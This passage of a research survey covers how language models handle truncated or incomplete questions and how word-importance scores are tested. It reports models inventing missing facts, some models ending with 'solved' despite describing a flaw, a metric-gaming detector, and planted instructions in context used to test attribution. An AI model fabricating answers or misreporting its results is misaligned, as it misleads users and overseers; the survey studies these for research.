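A researcher can test whether a model uses the rest of the question by adding a second date to the passage. Suppose a model answers "1931" to both "When" and "When did Lindqvist repair the bridge?" The researcher then adds that Lindqvist painted the bridge in 1950 and asks when she painted it. If the model still answers 1931, it has missed the verb, which now determines the answer. If it answers 1950, it can use the verb when the passage requires it. AddSent is a harder version of this test because it adds sentences that resemble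 the question but don't answer it.

If a passage contains two equally likely dates, a guess based on "when" alone should have a confidence of about 0.5. In the Broncos example, "Where did practice Super?" could refer to either team's practice site, so DrQA's choice of "Stanford University" was reasonable, but its combined confidence of 0.84 was too high.

A single candidate doesn't justify complete confidence either, if the passage may not contain the answer. If a share u of questions are unanswerable and the question word doesn't help identify them, a guess among m candidates is right (1 − u)/m of the time. When the passage has one date and half the questions are unanswerable, guessing that date is right half the time. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 is answerable, so training on it doesn't teach a model this caution.

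Some regularities are also safer to use than others. A "when" question calls for a time in nearly any passage, so a model can safely use the word to narrow the candidates. The first row of a table lists the winner only if the table is sorted that way. Neural Programmer's tables were not guaranteed to be sorted this way, and its accuracy fell when the tables changed.

Whether a model's reliance on answer options is a problem depends on whether people will provide them when they use the model. In an exam or a form with fixed choices, comparing the options is part of the task. Most requests to chatbots don't include any. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions. A model that needs options to find the answer wouldn't have them in nearly all the other tasks.

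## Large language models given shortened or damaged questions

Many questions that people ask chatbots come without a passage, an image or answer options, so deleting words from the question can remove information that the answer depends on. In the SQuAD experiments, by contrast, the passage still contained the answer even when DrQA's question had been cut to "did". A large language model can also ask what the user means or point out that something is missing, which DrQA could not do. Experiments differ in whether they count such a response as correct.

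### Filtering questions by part of speech

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested whether people can save money by writing to language models in clipped, ungrammatical English. A program labelled each word in a prompt by part of speech and deleted whole classes of words, cutting more at each level.

One of the prompts comes from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The table shows the rules applied to the last sentence of the problem.

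| Level | Words kept | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market? |
| 1 | All except determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs such as "can" | How much dollars does she make day farmers' market? |
| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | dollars does make day farmers market |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | dollars day farmers market |
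| 4 | The first 15 words of level 3 | (nothing) |

At level 4, the whole problem reads "Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast morning muffins friends day four remainder farmers market". The price of an egg comes later in the original text, so nobody could work out the answer, $18, from these words.

The other four datasets were ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages). The filter also removed words from the passages and answer options, so these experiments aren't searches for sufficient subsets in the sense used so far, which requires an unchanged context.

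The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The identifier listed for GPT-5.4 belongs to an August 2025 version of GPT-5, so that model may be older than its label suggests. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent.

| Questions | Model | Full | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
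|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | GPT-5.4 | 90.5 | 56.1 | 24.5 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| MMLU science | GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 44.2 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 29.7 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o | 81.5 | 74.1 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
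| BoolQ | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 46.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

Level 1, which removes little besides function words, lowered the scores of the three models in the GSM8K rows by 8 to 31 points. Level 2 also removes pronouns, adjectives, adverbs and question words, so the Janet problem no longer contains "how much". This lowered scores by a further 38 to 52 points. Each step removes several classes of words, so the results don't show which class caused the drop.

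Arithmetic and factual questions did not differ consistently. At level 1, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of its full accuracy on arithmetic, 70% on MMLU science and 62% on ARC-Easy, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept less on arithmetic (60%) than on BoolQ (79%).

The scores at levels 3 and 4 are hard to interpret because Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered the maximum response length at each level, from 400 tokens for full questions to 300, 200, 150 and finally 20. Their program counted a response as wrong if it could not find an answer in it. Claude Haiku 4.5's responses to CommonsenseQA averaged 147 tokens at level 3 and exactly 20 at level 4, so most of them probably hit the limit before reaching an answer.

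The same problem seems to affect BoolQ. GPT-4o scored 5.7% at level 3, whereas guessing "yes" or "no" would be right about half the time, so most of its responses can't have contained an answer that the program recognised. Some may have asked what the question was, which would be reasonable because the question had been reduced to a list of nouns.

Even some of the scores on full questions are unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4% on the full GSM8K problems, but 95.1% when instructed to reason step by step and put the answer on a separate last line.

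Adeyemi and colleagues also tried LLMLingua-2, a program trained to choose which words to keep. When it kept about as many words as level 1 does, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66% on GSM8K, compared with 46.8% at level 1. The model's accuracy therefore seems to depend on which words remain as well as how many.

When LLMLingua-2 removed about half the words, three models scored 20% to 35%. In the Janet problem, it deleted "four", the number of eggs used for baking, so no model could calculate the correct answer, $18, from the remaining text. Low scores are therefore partly to be expected from models that read the question properly.

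### Causal questions with essential facts removed

Deleting essential facts did much less harm in a study by Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They used CLadder, a program published in 2023 that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect from templates. Each item gives background conditions, a causal graph (a statement of which things affect which), some probabilities, and then the question itself.

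Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions. When they removed the background conditions, the graph or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they then removed the first probability, the second probability or all the probabilities, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

A simple shortcut explains part of this. Suppose 40% of untreated patients and 70% of treated patients recover, and the question is whether treatment increases the chance of recovery. A model can compare the two numbers and answer "yes", or "no" if the question is whether treatment decreases it. In CLadder's questions about average effects, this comparison nearly always gives the right answer, even when the text contains as many as seven probabilities.

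Sometimes the comparison is the correct method. Let X be the treatment and Y recovery. If nothing affects both of them, the effect of the treatment is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) - P(Y=1 \mid X=0) = 0.70 - 0.40 = 0.30$$

If a third factor Z, such as age, affects both, a reader has to compare patients of the same age and then average over the ages:

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\bigl[P(Y=1 \mid X=1, z) - P(Y=1 \mid X=0, z)\bigr]$$

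The result can have the opposite sign from the simple comparison. For example, a helpful treatment can look harmful if mostly older, sicker patients receive it. The graph shows which formula to use, but a model that ignores the graph will score almost as well if the two formulas rarely give different answers on the test.

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted one token at a time from questions given to GPT-5.2, running each full question and each shortened version 100 times. GPT-5.2 answered one question about hard-working people correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to about 0% when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, GPT-5.2 was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

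"Hard" was a necessary word by the definition used here, although a person would treat "-working" as a typing error. This is one of the most extreme cases, and Clarke and colleagues do not report how often such reversals occurred. They also do not state whether GPT-5.2 could reason before answering. This matters because it scored 74.9% on questions of this type without reasoning and 99.1% with it. A model that must estimate an average without writing out the calculation may well be more likely to change its answer when the question is damaged.

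### Whether the models learned CLadder's patterns

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned superficial patterns from them. Such patterns do exist and are easy to learn. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using features such as question length, certain phrases and the first two probabilities. Training on 2,000 CLadder questions raised the scores of four open language models from between 52% and 64% to above 80%. CLadder's questions have been public for years, so current models could easily have seen them.

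A model can do well on the damaged questions without having seen CLadder. About a quarter of the questions ask only how likely an outcome is, or whether two things occur together. The probabilities are enough to answer these without a graph. For other questions, a reader may reasonably assume that no unmentioned factor interferes, as people usually do with textbook problems.

One remaining probability can also support a sensible guess. Suppose the text says only that 70% of treated patients recover. If the missing rate for untreated patients is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, there is a 70% chance that it is lower, so "yes" is the better guess. If the known rates are also spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this method is right 75% of the time. The models scored between 61% and 71% after the deletions.

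Some questions can be answered without the probabilities. In one of CLadder's graphs, two things both affect a third but not each other, so a model that reasons correctly from the graph can tell that changing one won't affect the other. In other cases, everyday knowledge may point to the right answer. The 50% benchmark is therefore too low, and scoring above it doesn't by itself show that a model relies on superficial patterns.

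Scores on particular question types also fit the explanation unevenly. In CLadder's questions about collider bias, a misleading association that appears when people select cases by a shared effect, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation. The random forest scored 100% on these questions. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% and GPT-5.2 only 58.6%. The two lower scores are surprising if those models had learned CLadder's patterns.

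On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, the random forest scored 48.6%, about the same as guessing. The three GPT models scored between 88.9% and 94.0% with reasoning, so they must have used something that the forest's features don't capture.

Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with abstract variable names. The commercial models all scored close to 50%, which is evidence that their success on CLadder does not carry over. But the open models the researchers had trained on CLadder scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, and the random forest scored 79%. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should have scored higher too.

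The deletion experiments are good evidence that a model can score high on CLadder without carrying out all the steps of formal causal reasoning. They are much weaker evidence of where the models' shortcuts came from. Questions where the simple comparison gives the wrong answer would be a more direct test, especially if models could also answer "cannot tell".

### Questions with a missing premise

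In other studies, the right response is to recognise that information is missing. To create incomplete questions, *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) takes a problem, deletes a random sentence that contains a number, and asks a language model whether the problem can still be solved. If not, the shortened problem becomes a test item.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 274 damaged problems that people checked. In one original problem, a student gains five points for each right answer and loses two for each wrong one. Olivia answers all ten questions and scores 29, so she got seven right. In the damaged version, right answers still add points and wrong ones still subtract them, but the amounts are missing. Models often invent the missing values and return a number.

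Tong and colleagues gave each response one of five scores:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Invents the missing information without saying so | 0 |
| States an assumption and gives a definite answer | 25 |
| Declines to answer | 50 |
| Gives a formula that includes the unknown | 75 |
| Asks for the missing information | 100 |

GPT-5 had the highest average score of the models compared, at 20.07. The others, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, averaged between 4 and 12. Every response without a definite answer scores at least 50, so GPT-5 can have given such responses to no more than about 40% of the questions.

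Some of these items seem harsh. One problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n and asks for [11]. The damaged version restricts the definition to numbers below 10, and a model fails if it applies the definition to 11 anyway. Many people would do the same, assuming the restriction was a mistake. All the models scored lowest on this type of change.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that several open and commercial models declined to answer between 18.6% and 41.4% of the time. For two open reasoning models, the researchers also had another language model check whether the written reasoning mentioned the missing information.

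| Measure (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the gap | 45.3 | 52.9 |
| Model declines to answer | 18.6 | 21.1 |
| Model declines when told to check for gaps first | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Correct on complete questions | 91.8 | 97.5 |
| Correct on complete questions when told to check first | 89.1 | 94.0 |

When the reasoning mentioned the gap, the model still gave an answer more than half the time. Telling the models to check first made them decline to answer roughly three times as often, but lowered their scores on complete questions by about three points. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often don't indicate this in their responses.

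Training models to reason at length may be one reason they answer questions that lack necessary information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that such training reduced abstention by 24% on average. In examples from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), models without this training quickly identify the missing information, while reasoning models write at length and then invent an answer. Most problems used in this training have a definite solution, so models have little chance to learn that declining can be right.

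People recognise unanswerable questions better than reasoning models do, at least when the questions are simple. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared 83 people with reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and every model did worse than the people. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued reasoning.

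The comparison somewhat favours the people because they saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to write their own responses. However, the models were told in their instructions that information might be missing.

These results resemble Feng and colleagues' earlier finding that DrQA stayed confident on reduced questions that people could seldom answer. In both cases, a model gives a definite answer where a person would hesitate. But DrQA had to choose a span from the passage, which still contained the necessary facts, and its questions were reduced to fragments. The newer studies use fluent questions that lack a fact, and they mostly record what a model writes rather than the probability it assigns to its answer.

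A language model's behaviour can also change a good deal with its instructions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With that sentence, Llama 3.1 8B also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

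Some newer models are very good at rejecting a related kind of flawed question. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) changed one value or assumption in each of 30 mechanics problems to make it physically impossible. In one problem, a gauge reading shows that the end of a beam moved down, but the other numbers imply that it lifted. The models had to end each response with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn them about flaws.

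Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. A contradiction may be easier to detect than a missing premise, because the calculation can expose it. The "cannot solve" option also signals that declining is possible. These results therefore don't show how often Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would detect a missing premise in an ordinary conversation.

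The required label can also fail to reflect a flaw that the response describes, so a program that reads only the label would miss it. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 responses described the flaw, and 11 solved a corrected version of the problem, but all 12 still ended with "solved".

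## Testing whether word-importance scores are right

Many of the experiments on shortened and altered questions used importance scores to choose which words to change. Those scores are difficult to check. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that people compute such scores because they can't see how the model reached its answer, so there are no correct scores to compare them with.

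One substitute is a list of words that people consider important, but a model may use different ones. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested this on film reviews. A model's attention weights matched people's choices much better than LIME's scores did (0.42 against 0.28, where random scores gave 0.26). Yet removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.19 on average, while removing the words with the most attention lowered it by 0.13.

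### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues measure the effect of keeping or removing the words that an explanation selects. Let r be those words, q_r the question with only those words and q₋ᵣ the question without them. If y is the model's original answer, the two scores are

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y \mid q, c) - P(y \mid q_r, c)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(y \mid q, c) - P(y \mid q_{-r}, c)$$

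Sufficiency is how much the probability of the model's answer falls when only the chosen words are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those words are removed. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives the answer "1950" a probability of 0.80 for "When was the bridge painted?", 0.75 for "When painted?" and 0.20 for "was the bridge?" The explanation "When painted" then has a sufficiency of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0.60.

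A sufficient subset can have a poor sufficiency score. In the Broncos example, DrQA still answered "Stanford University" to "did practice Super?", but the product of its start and end confidences fell from 0.80 to 0.20, giving a sufficiency score of 0.60.

Comprehensiveness can also be low for a word that the model uses. If either "cost" or "pounds" is enough for the model to find a price, removing "cost" alone has no effect. An explanation has to include both words to score well.

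DeYoung and colleagues score a ranking of words by removing or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaging the results. These percentages suit long documents, but in a ten-word question 1% and 5% are both less than one word, so a researcher would have to remove or keep a whole number of words instead.

### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

On six of the seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues tested, LIME scored better on sufficiency and comprehensiveness than attention weights or simple gradients. LIME has an advantage on this test because it learns its scores from the model's outputs on shortened texts, and the test measures the model's outputs on other shortened texts.

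Zhou and Shah proved that, on some tests, a particular scoring method always gets the best possible result. One such test removes each word separately and checks whether removing higher-scoring words lowers the model's confidence more. Leave-one-out importance defines a word's score as that drop in confidence, so its rank correlation on this test is always perfect. That correlation doesn't show anything about how the model uses the words together.

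SHAP is another method based on deletion. Imagine starting with no words and adding them one at a time in a random order. A word's score, called its Shapley value, is the average rise in the model's output when that word is added, taken over all possible orders. For a question with n words,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\bigr]$$

where R is any set of the other words and v(R) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in R come before word i.

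The invented model answers the Grand Canyon question correctly if "type" is present, or if "rock" and "Canyon" both are. Adding "type" raises the output from 0 to 1 unless the other two words are already there. It therefore raises the output in four of the six possible orders of adding the words, so its SHAP score is 0.67. "Rock" raises the output only in the order "Canyon", "rock", "type", so its score is 0.17, and "Canyon" has the same score. The scores sum to 1, the true output for the full question, whereas LIME's linear model predicted 1.25. But SHAP's scores don't show that "rock" and "Canyon" only work together.

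Zhou and Shah compared several methods on a model that classifies sentences from film reviews. They also searched directly for the ranking with the best difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Simple gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
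| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

Scoring words by deleting them doesn't guarantee a high score on these measures. Leave-one-out, which removes only one word at a time, has slightly lower comprehensiveness than integrated gradients. LIME and SHAP also measure the effects of removing several words together, as the test does.

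Zhou and Shah conclude that researchers who trust these measures should search directly for the explanation that scores best on them. In their experiments, the search also did well on tests with a known right answer, which is some evidence that it found more than quirks of the measure. But its high scores in the table are not independent evidence, because the search optimized those scores.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a model can get high scores without better explanations. They added a program that detects whether the input is a complete text, only the selected words, or the text without them. The program leaves the model's output on complete texts unchanged but alters its confidence on the other two kinds of input. Suppose a model is 0.7 confident that a review is positive, and 0.4 confident when the selected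 words are removed. Comprehensiveness, which is the drop in confidence, is 0.3. If the program sets the confidence without those words to 0, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7.

On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than LIME's ordinary score of 0.38. The model's predictions on complete reviews were as accurate as before. The experiment shows that two models can treat complete texts identically and get very different scores, although ordinary models don't contain such a program.

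### Predicting the effect of realistic edits

Ye and colleagues avoided fragments by testing whether importance scores predict how a model responds to complete, edited inputs. For each question, they wrote or collected edited versions and recorded whether the model changed its answer. They then tried to predict this from the scores on the original question alone. If the total score of certain words exceeded a threshold, the prediction was that the model used those words. They tested RoBERTa models in three settings:

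- **Yes/no questions.** These ask whether two things share a property, such as whether two films are both documentaries. The researchers changed the property in the passage. High scores for the property words should mean that the answer changes.
- **Two-part questions.** One example asks what government position a certain woman held, and a second part of the question identifies her. The researchers added a sentence to the passage that answered only the first part. If the first part has most of the question's total score, the sentence should mislead the model.
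- **SQuAD questions with AddSent sentences.** High scores for names and numbers in the question should mean that the model resists the added sentence.

The documentary question shows how importance scores can be misleading. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both film descriptions, which suggests that the model compared the two descriptions. But the model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced the word with "romance" in one or both of them.

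The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method predicted the model's behaviour correctly.

| Method | What it scores | Yes/no | Two-part | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the commoner result | Nothing | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | Nothing | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | Words | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | Words | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | Words | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
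| DiffMask | Words | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago | Pairs of words | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution | Pairs of words | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs of words | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

DiffMask learns which words it can hide without changing the answer. Attention attribution applies a procedure like integrated gradients to the links between pairs of words in a transformer's attention mechanism. Ye and colleagues' layer-wise version changes one layer's links at a time, because changing all layers together can distort the gradients.

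Pairs of words matter in reading comprehension because a model has to match the question with the passage. Scores for pairs can show whether the model compared "documentary" in the passage with the other film's description, matched it with the question or responded to the word alone, which a high score for "documentary" doesn't show.

The results support this argument most clearly for yes/no questions, but even there the best pair method's 12-point lead is only six of 50 questions. On the two-part questions, it beats SHAP by one question. Scoring pairs isn't enough by itself, since Archipelago also scores pairs but did badly. Ye and colleagues note that Archipelago judges a pair after hiding nearly everything else, which can leave a meaningless input.

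All the percentages are somewhat inflated because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the same questions they used to measure it. For example, the model's confidence reached 64% on yes/no questions, but it scored 49.8 on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, where 50 is chance. LIME scored 73.6 on that measure and the best pair method scored 87.9, so both provided useful information.

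LIME and SHAP had no special advantage in this test, yet they predicted the model's behaviour at least as well as integrated gradients. That is better evidence for deletion-based scores than success on a deletion test. Reordering the paragraphs often changed the answer, but no method could predict its effect. Ye and colleagues suspect that the answer's position influenced the models, and scores for words or pairs of words cannot show this influence.

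### Scoring larger groups of words

In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" both sound negative, but together they express praise. A method that scores words separately gives each of them a positive score, so the scores don't show that the two words depend on each other. SPEX, a method from Kang and colleagues, can give the combination its own score.

It writes the model's output as a sum over groups of words:

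$$f(m) = \sum_k F(k)\,(-1)^{m \cdot k}$$

Here m is a row of ones and zeros that marks which words are present, k marks the words in a group and F(k) is that group's coefficient. The factor (−1)^(m·k) is 1 if an even number of the group's words are present and −1 if an odd number are. For two words and an output of 0 or 1, the coefficients are:

| Model's behaviour | Constant | Each single word | The pair |
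|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Needs only one of them | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The single-word coefficients are the same in both rows, just as integrated gradients gave the same word scores for two such models. Only the pair's coefficient differs in sign, and that sign shows whether the words work together or can replace each other.

Testing every subset of a long text is impractical. SPEX therefore assumes that only a few groups matter and uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so it can calculate the large coefficients from a limited number of runs. For 1,000 words or sentences, its formula gives about 38,000 runs. A later method, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to need fewer runs.

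On one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences of context, SPEX's top-scoring group of three was the same three sentences that people had marked as necessary. But SPEX's question-answering tests scored only the context, so the only evidence about question words comes from the trolley problem.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations that link words or longer stretches of text in a claim to those in the evidence for it. Similar links between a question and a passage would suit reading comprehension because they could show which part of the question the model matched with which sentence.

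### Scoring the context of language models

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to find where in a document a language model's answer came from. The method removes random sets of sentences from the context, leaves the question unchanged and fits a linear model to the log-odds of the original response, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds have no upper limit, so a sum of scores can't predict an impossible value the way LIME's did for the invented model.

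With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out on three datasets, including HotpotQA. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly checked whether the scores ranked the effects of deletions correctly, which is easier than predicting their size. This result and Kang and colleagues' finding that LIME explained only 38% of the variation on HotpotQA can therefore both hold. The ContextCite tests also use deletion, so they share the bias described above.

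Wang and colleagues created cases with a known right answer by planting misleading text in the context. In one test, they inserted the same instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. In another, they planted false passages among the search results for questions from Natural Questions. The table shows the share of each method's selected passages that contained planted text.

| Method | Repeated instruction | False passages |
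|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| LIME/ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Leave-one-out fails because removing one of the five copies of the instruction leaves four. LIME has a milder form of the same problem. If each passage has a 50% chance of being kept, all five copies disappear in only one run out of 32, or about 16 of the 500 runs that Wang and colleagues used. LIME therefore has little data on what the model does without the instruction.

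Wang and colleagues' TracLLM scores large groups of passages, discards the groups with low scores and splits the rest until single passages remain. Testing each passage alone worked just as well for the repeated instruction, and took about 4 seconds instead of 404, because any one copy was enough to produce the answer. Testing passages alone would fail if the answer required combining facts from two passages, such as that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. The best method depends on whether the relevant passages repeat the same information or must be combined, which a researcher may not know in advance.

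*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses passages that contradict what a model has memorised. One passage puts the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. As in the Space Needle test, the model's answer shows whether it used the passage or its memory, and good importance scores should show this too.

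The researchers tested four methods on five open models with up to 7 billion parameters. When they removed one token at a time, the five highest scores in the passage eliminated about 20% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used, although the results varied widely. MechLight, a new method based on the attention head that most favours the model's answer over its rival, eliminated about 17%. Integrated gradients and ordinary attention weights eliminated only about 9%, even though they had done well on conventional tests of faithfulness.

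With two long passages, integrated gradients and token removal tended to favour the later one, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. This continued when the researchers swapped the passages, so position affected the scores regardless of content. All four methods also became less accurate as the context grew.

This test provides a clear right answer about whether the model relied on the passage or its memory, but not about how important each word was. A model that answers from memory may still have processed the passage and rejected it, in which case high scores for the passage would not be wrong. MechLight also requires knowing both competing answers, which is rarely possible with an ordinary question.

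### Training models to predict deletions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to predict the effect of removing part of the input, instead of computing scores. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to the end of multiple-choice questions, ran Qwen3-8B with and without it, and used the results as training data.

After training, a copy of Qwen3-8B correctly predicted both whether the original model's answer would change and what the new answer would be in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data to predict Qwen's behaviour, was correct in 58.1% of cases. An untrained Qwen, which rarely predicted any change, was correct in 8.9%. Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that the trained copy learned to use information about its own processing, though its similarity to the original could also help in other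 ways.

The researchers removed an added hint, not words from the question itself. The effect of removing "rock" or "found" could be harder to predict, because those words are part of the problem and may interact. For a short question, deleting the word and rerunning the model is also easier than predicting the effect. Predictions would save more time when there are many possible deletions, but a researcher would still need to check a sample of the predictions against real runs.

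### What to report about question words

Most of the recent methods score the context, as the table shows.

| Study | What the method scores |
|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Words in the question and passage, and pairs of them |
| Kang and colleagues | Parts of the context; words of the prompt in the trolley case |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Sentences in the context |
| Wang and colleagues | Passages in the context |
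| Sun and colleagues | The whole input, but they tested only the scores for context words |
| Li and colleagues | No scores; predicts the effect of removing a hint after the question |

Of these studies, only Ye and colleagues systematically tested scores for question words, and they used RoBERTa readers. Success at finding an important passage doesn't show that a method can find the important words in a question. A researcher who claims that certain question words drive an answer should therefore report:

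1. The model's answer and confidence with an empty question and the same context.
2. The scoring method, its settings, the answer it explains and how much the ranking varies between runs.
3. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the chosen words, compared with those of the same number of random words.
4. Any other small sets of words that preserve the answer. For questions of up to about ten words, the researcher can test every subset.
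5. The effect of replacing high-scoring and low-scoring words in complete questions, with people checking which replacements change the right answer.
6. Whether the context contains another plausible answer, and whether the results hold for models trained with different random seeds.

The replacements test the claim most directly. The researcher should choose them before seeing the model's new answers, then check whether the scores predict changes in the answer better than the model's original confidence does. If they don't, the researcher can still report which fragments preserved the answer, but has no good evidence that the words in those fragments drove the answer to the full question.
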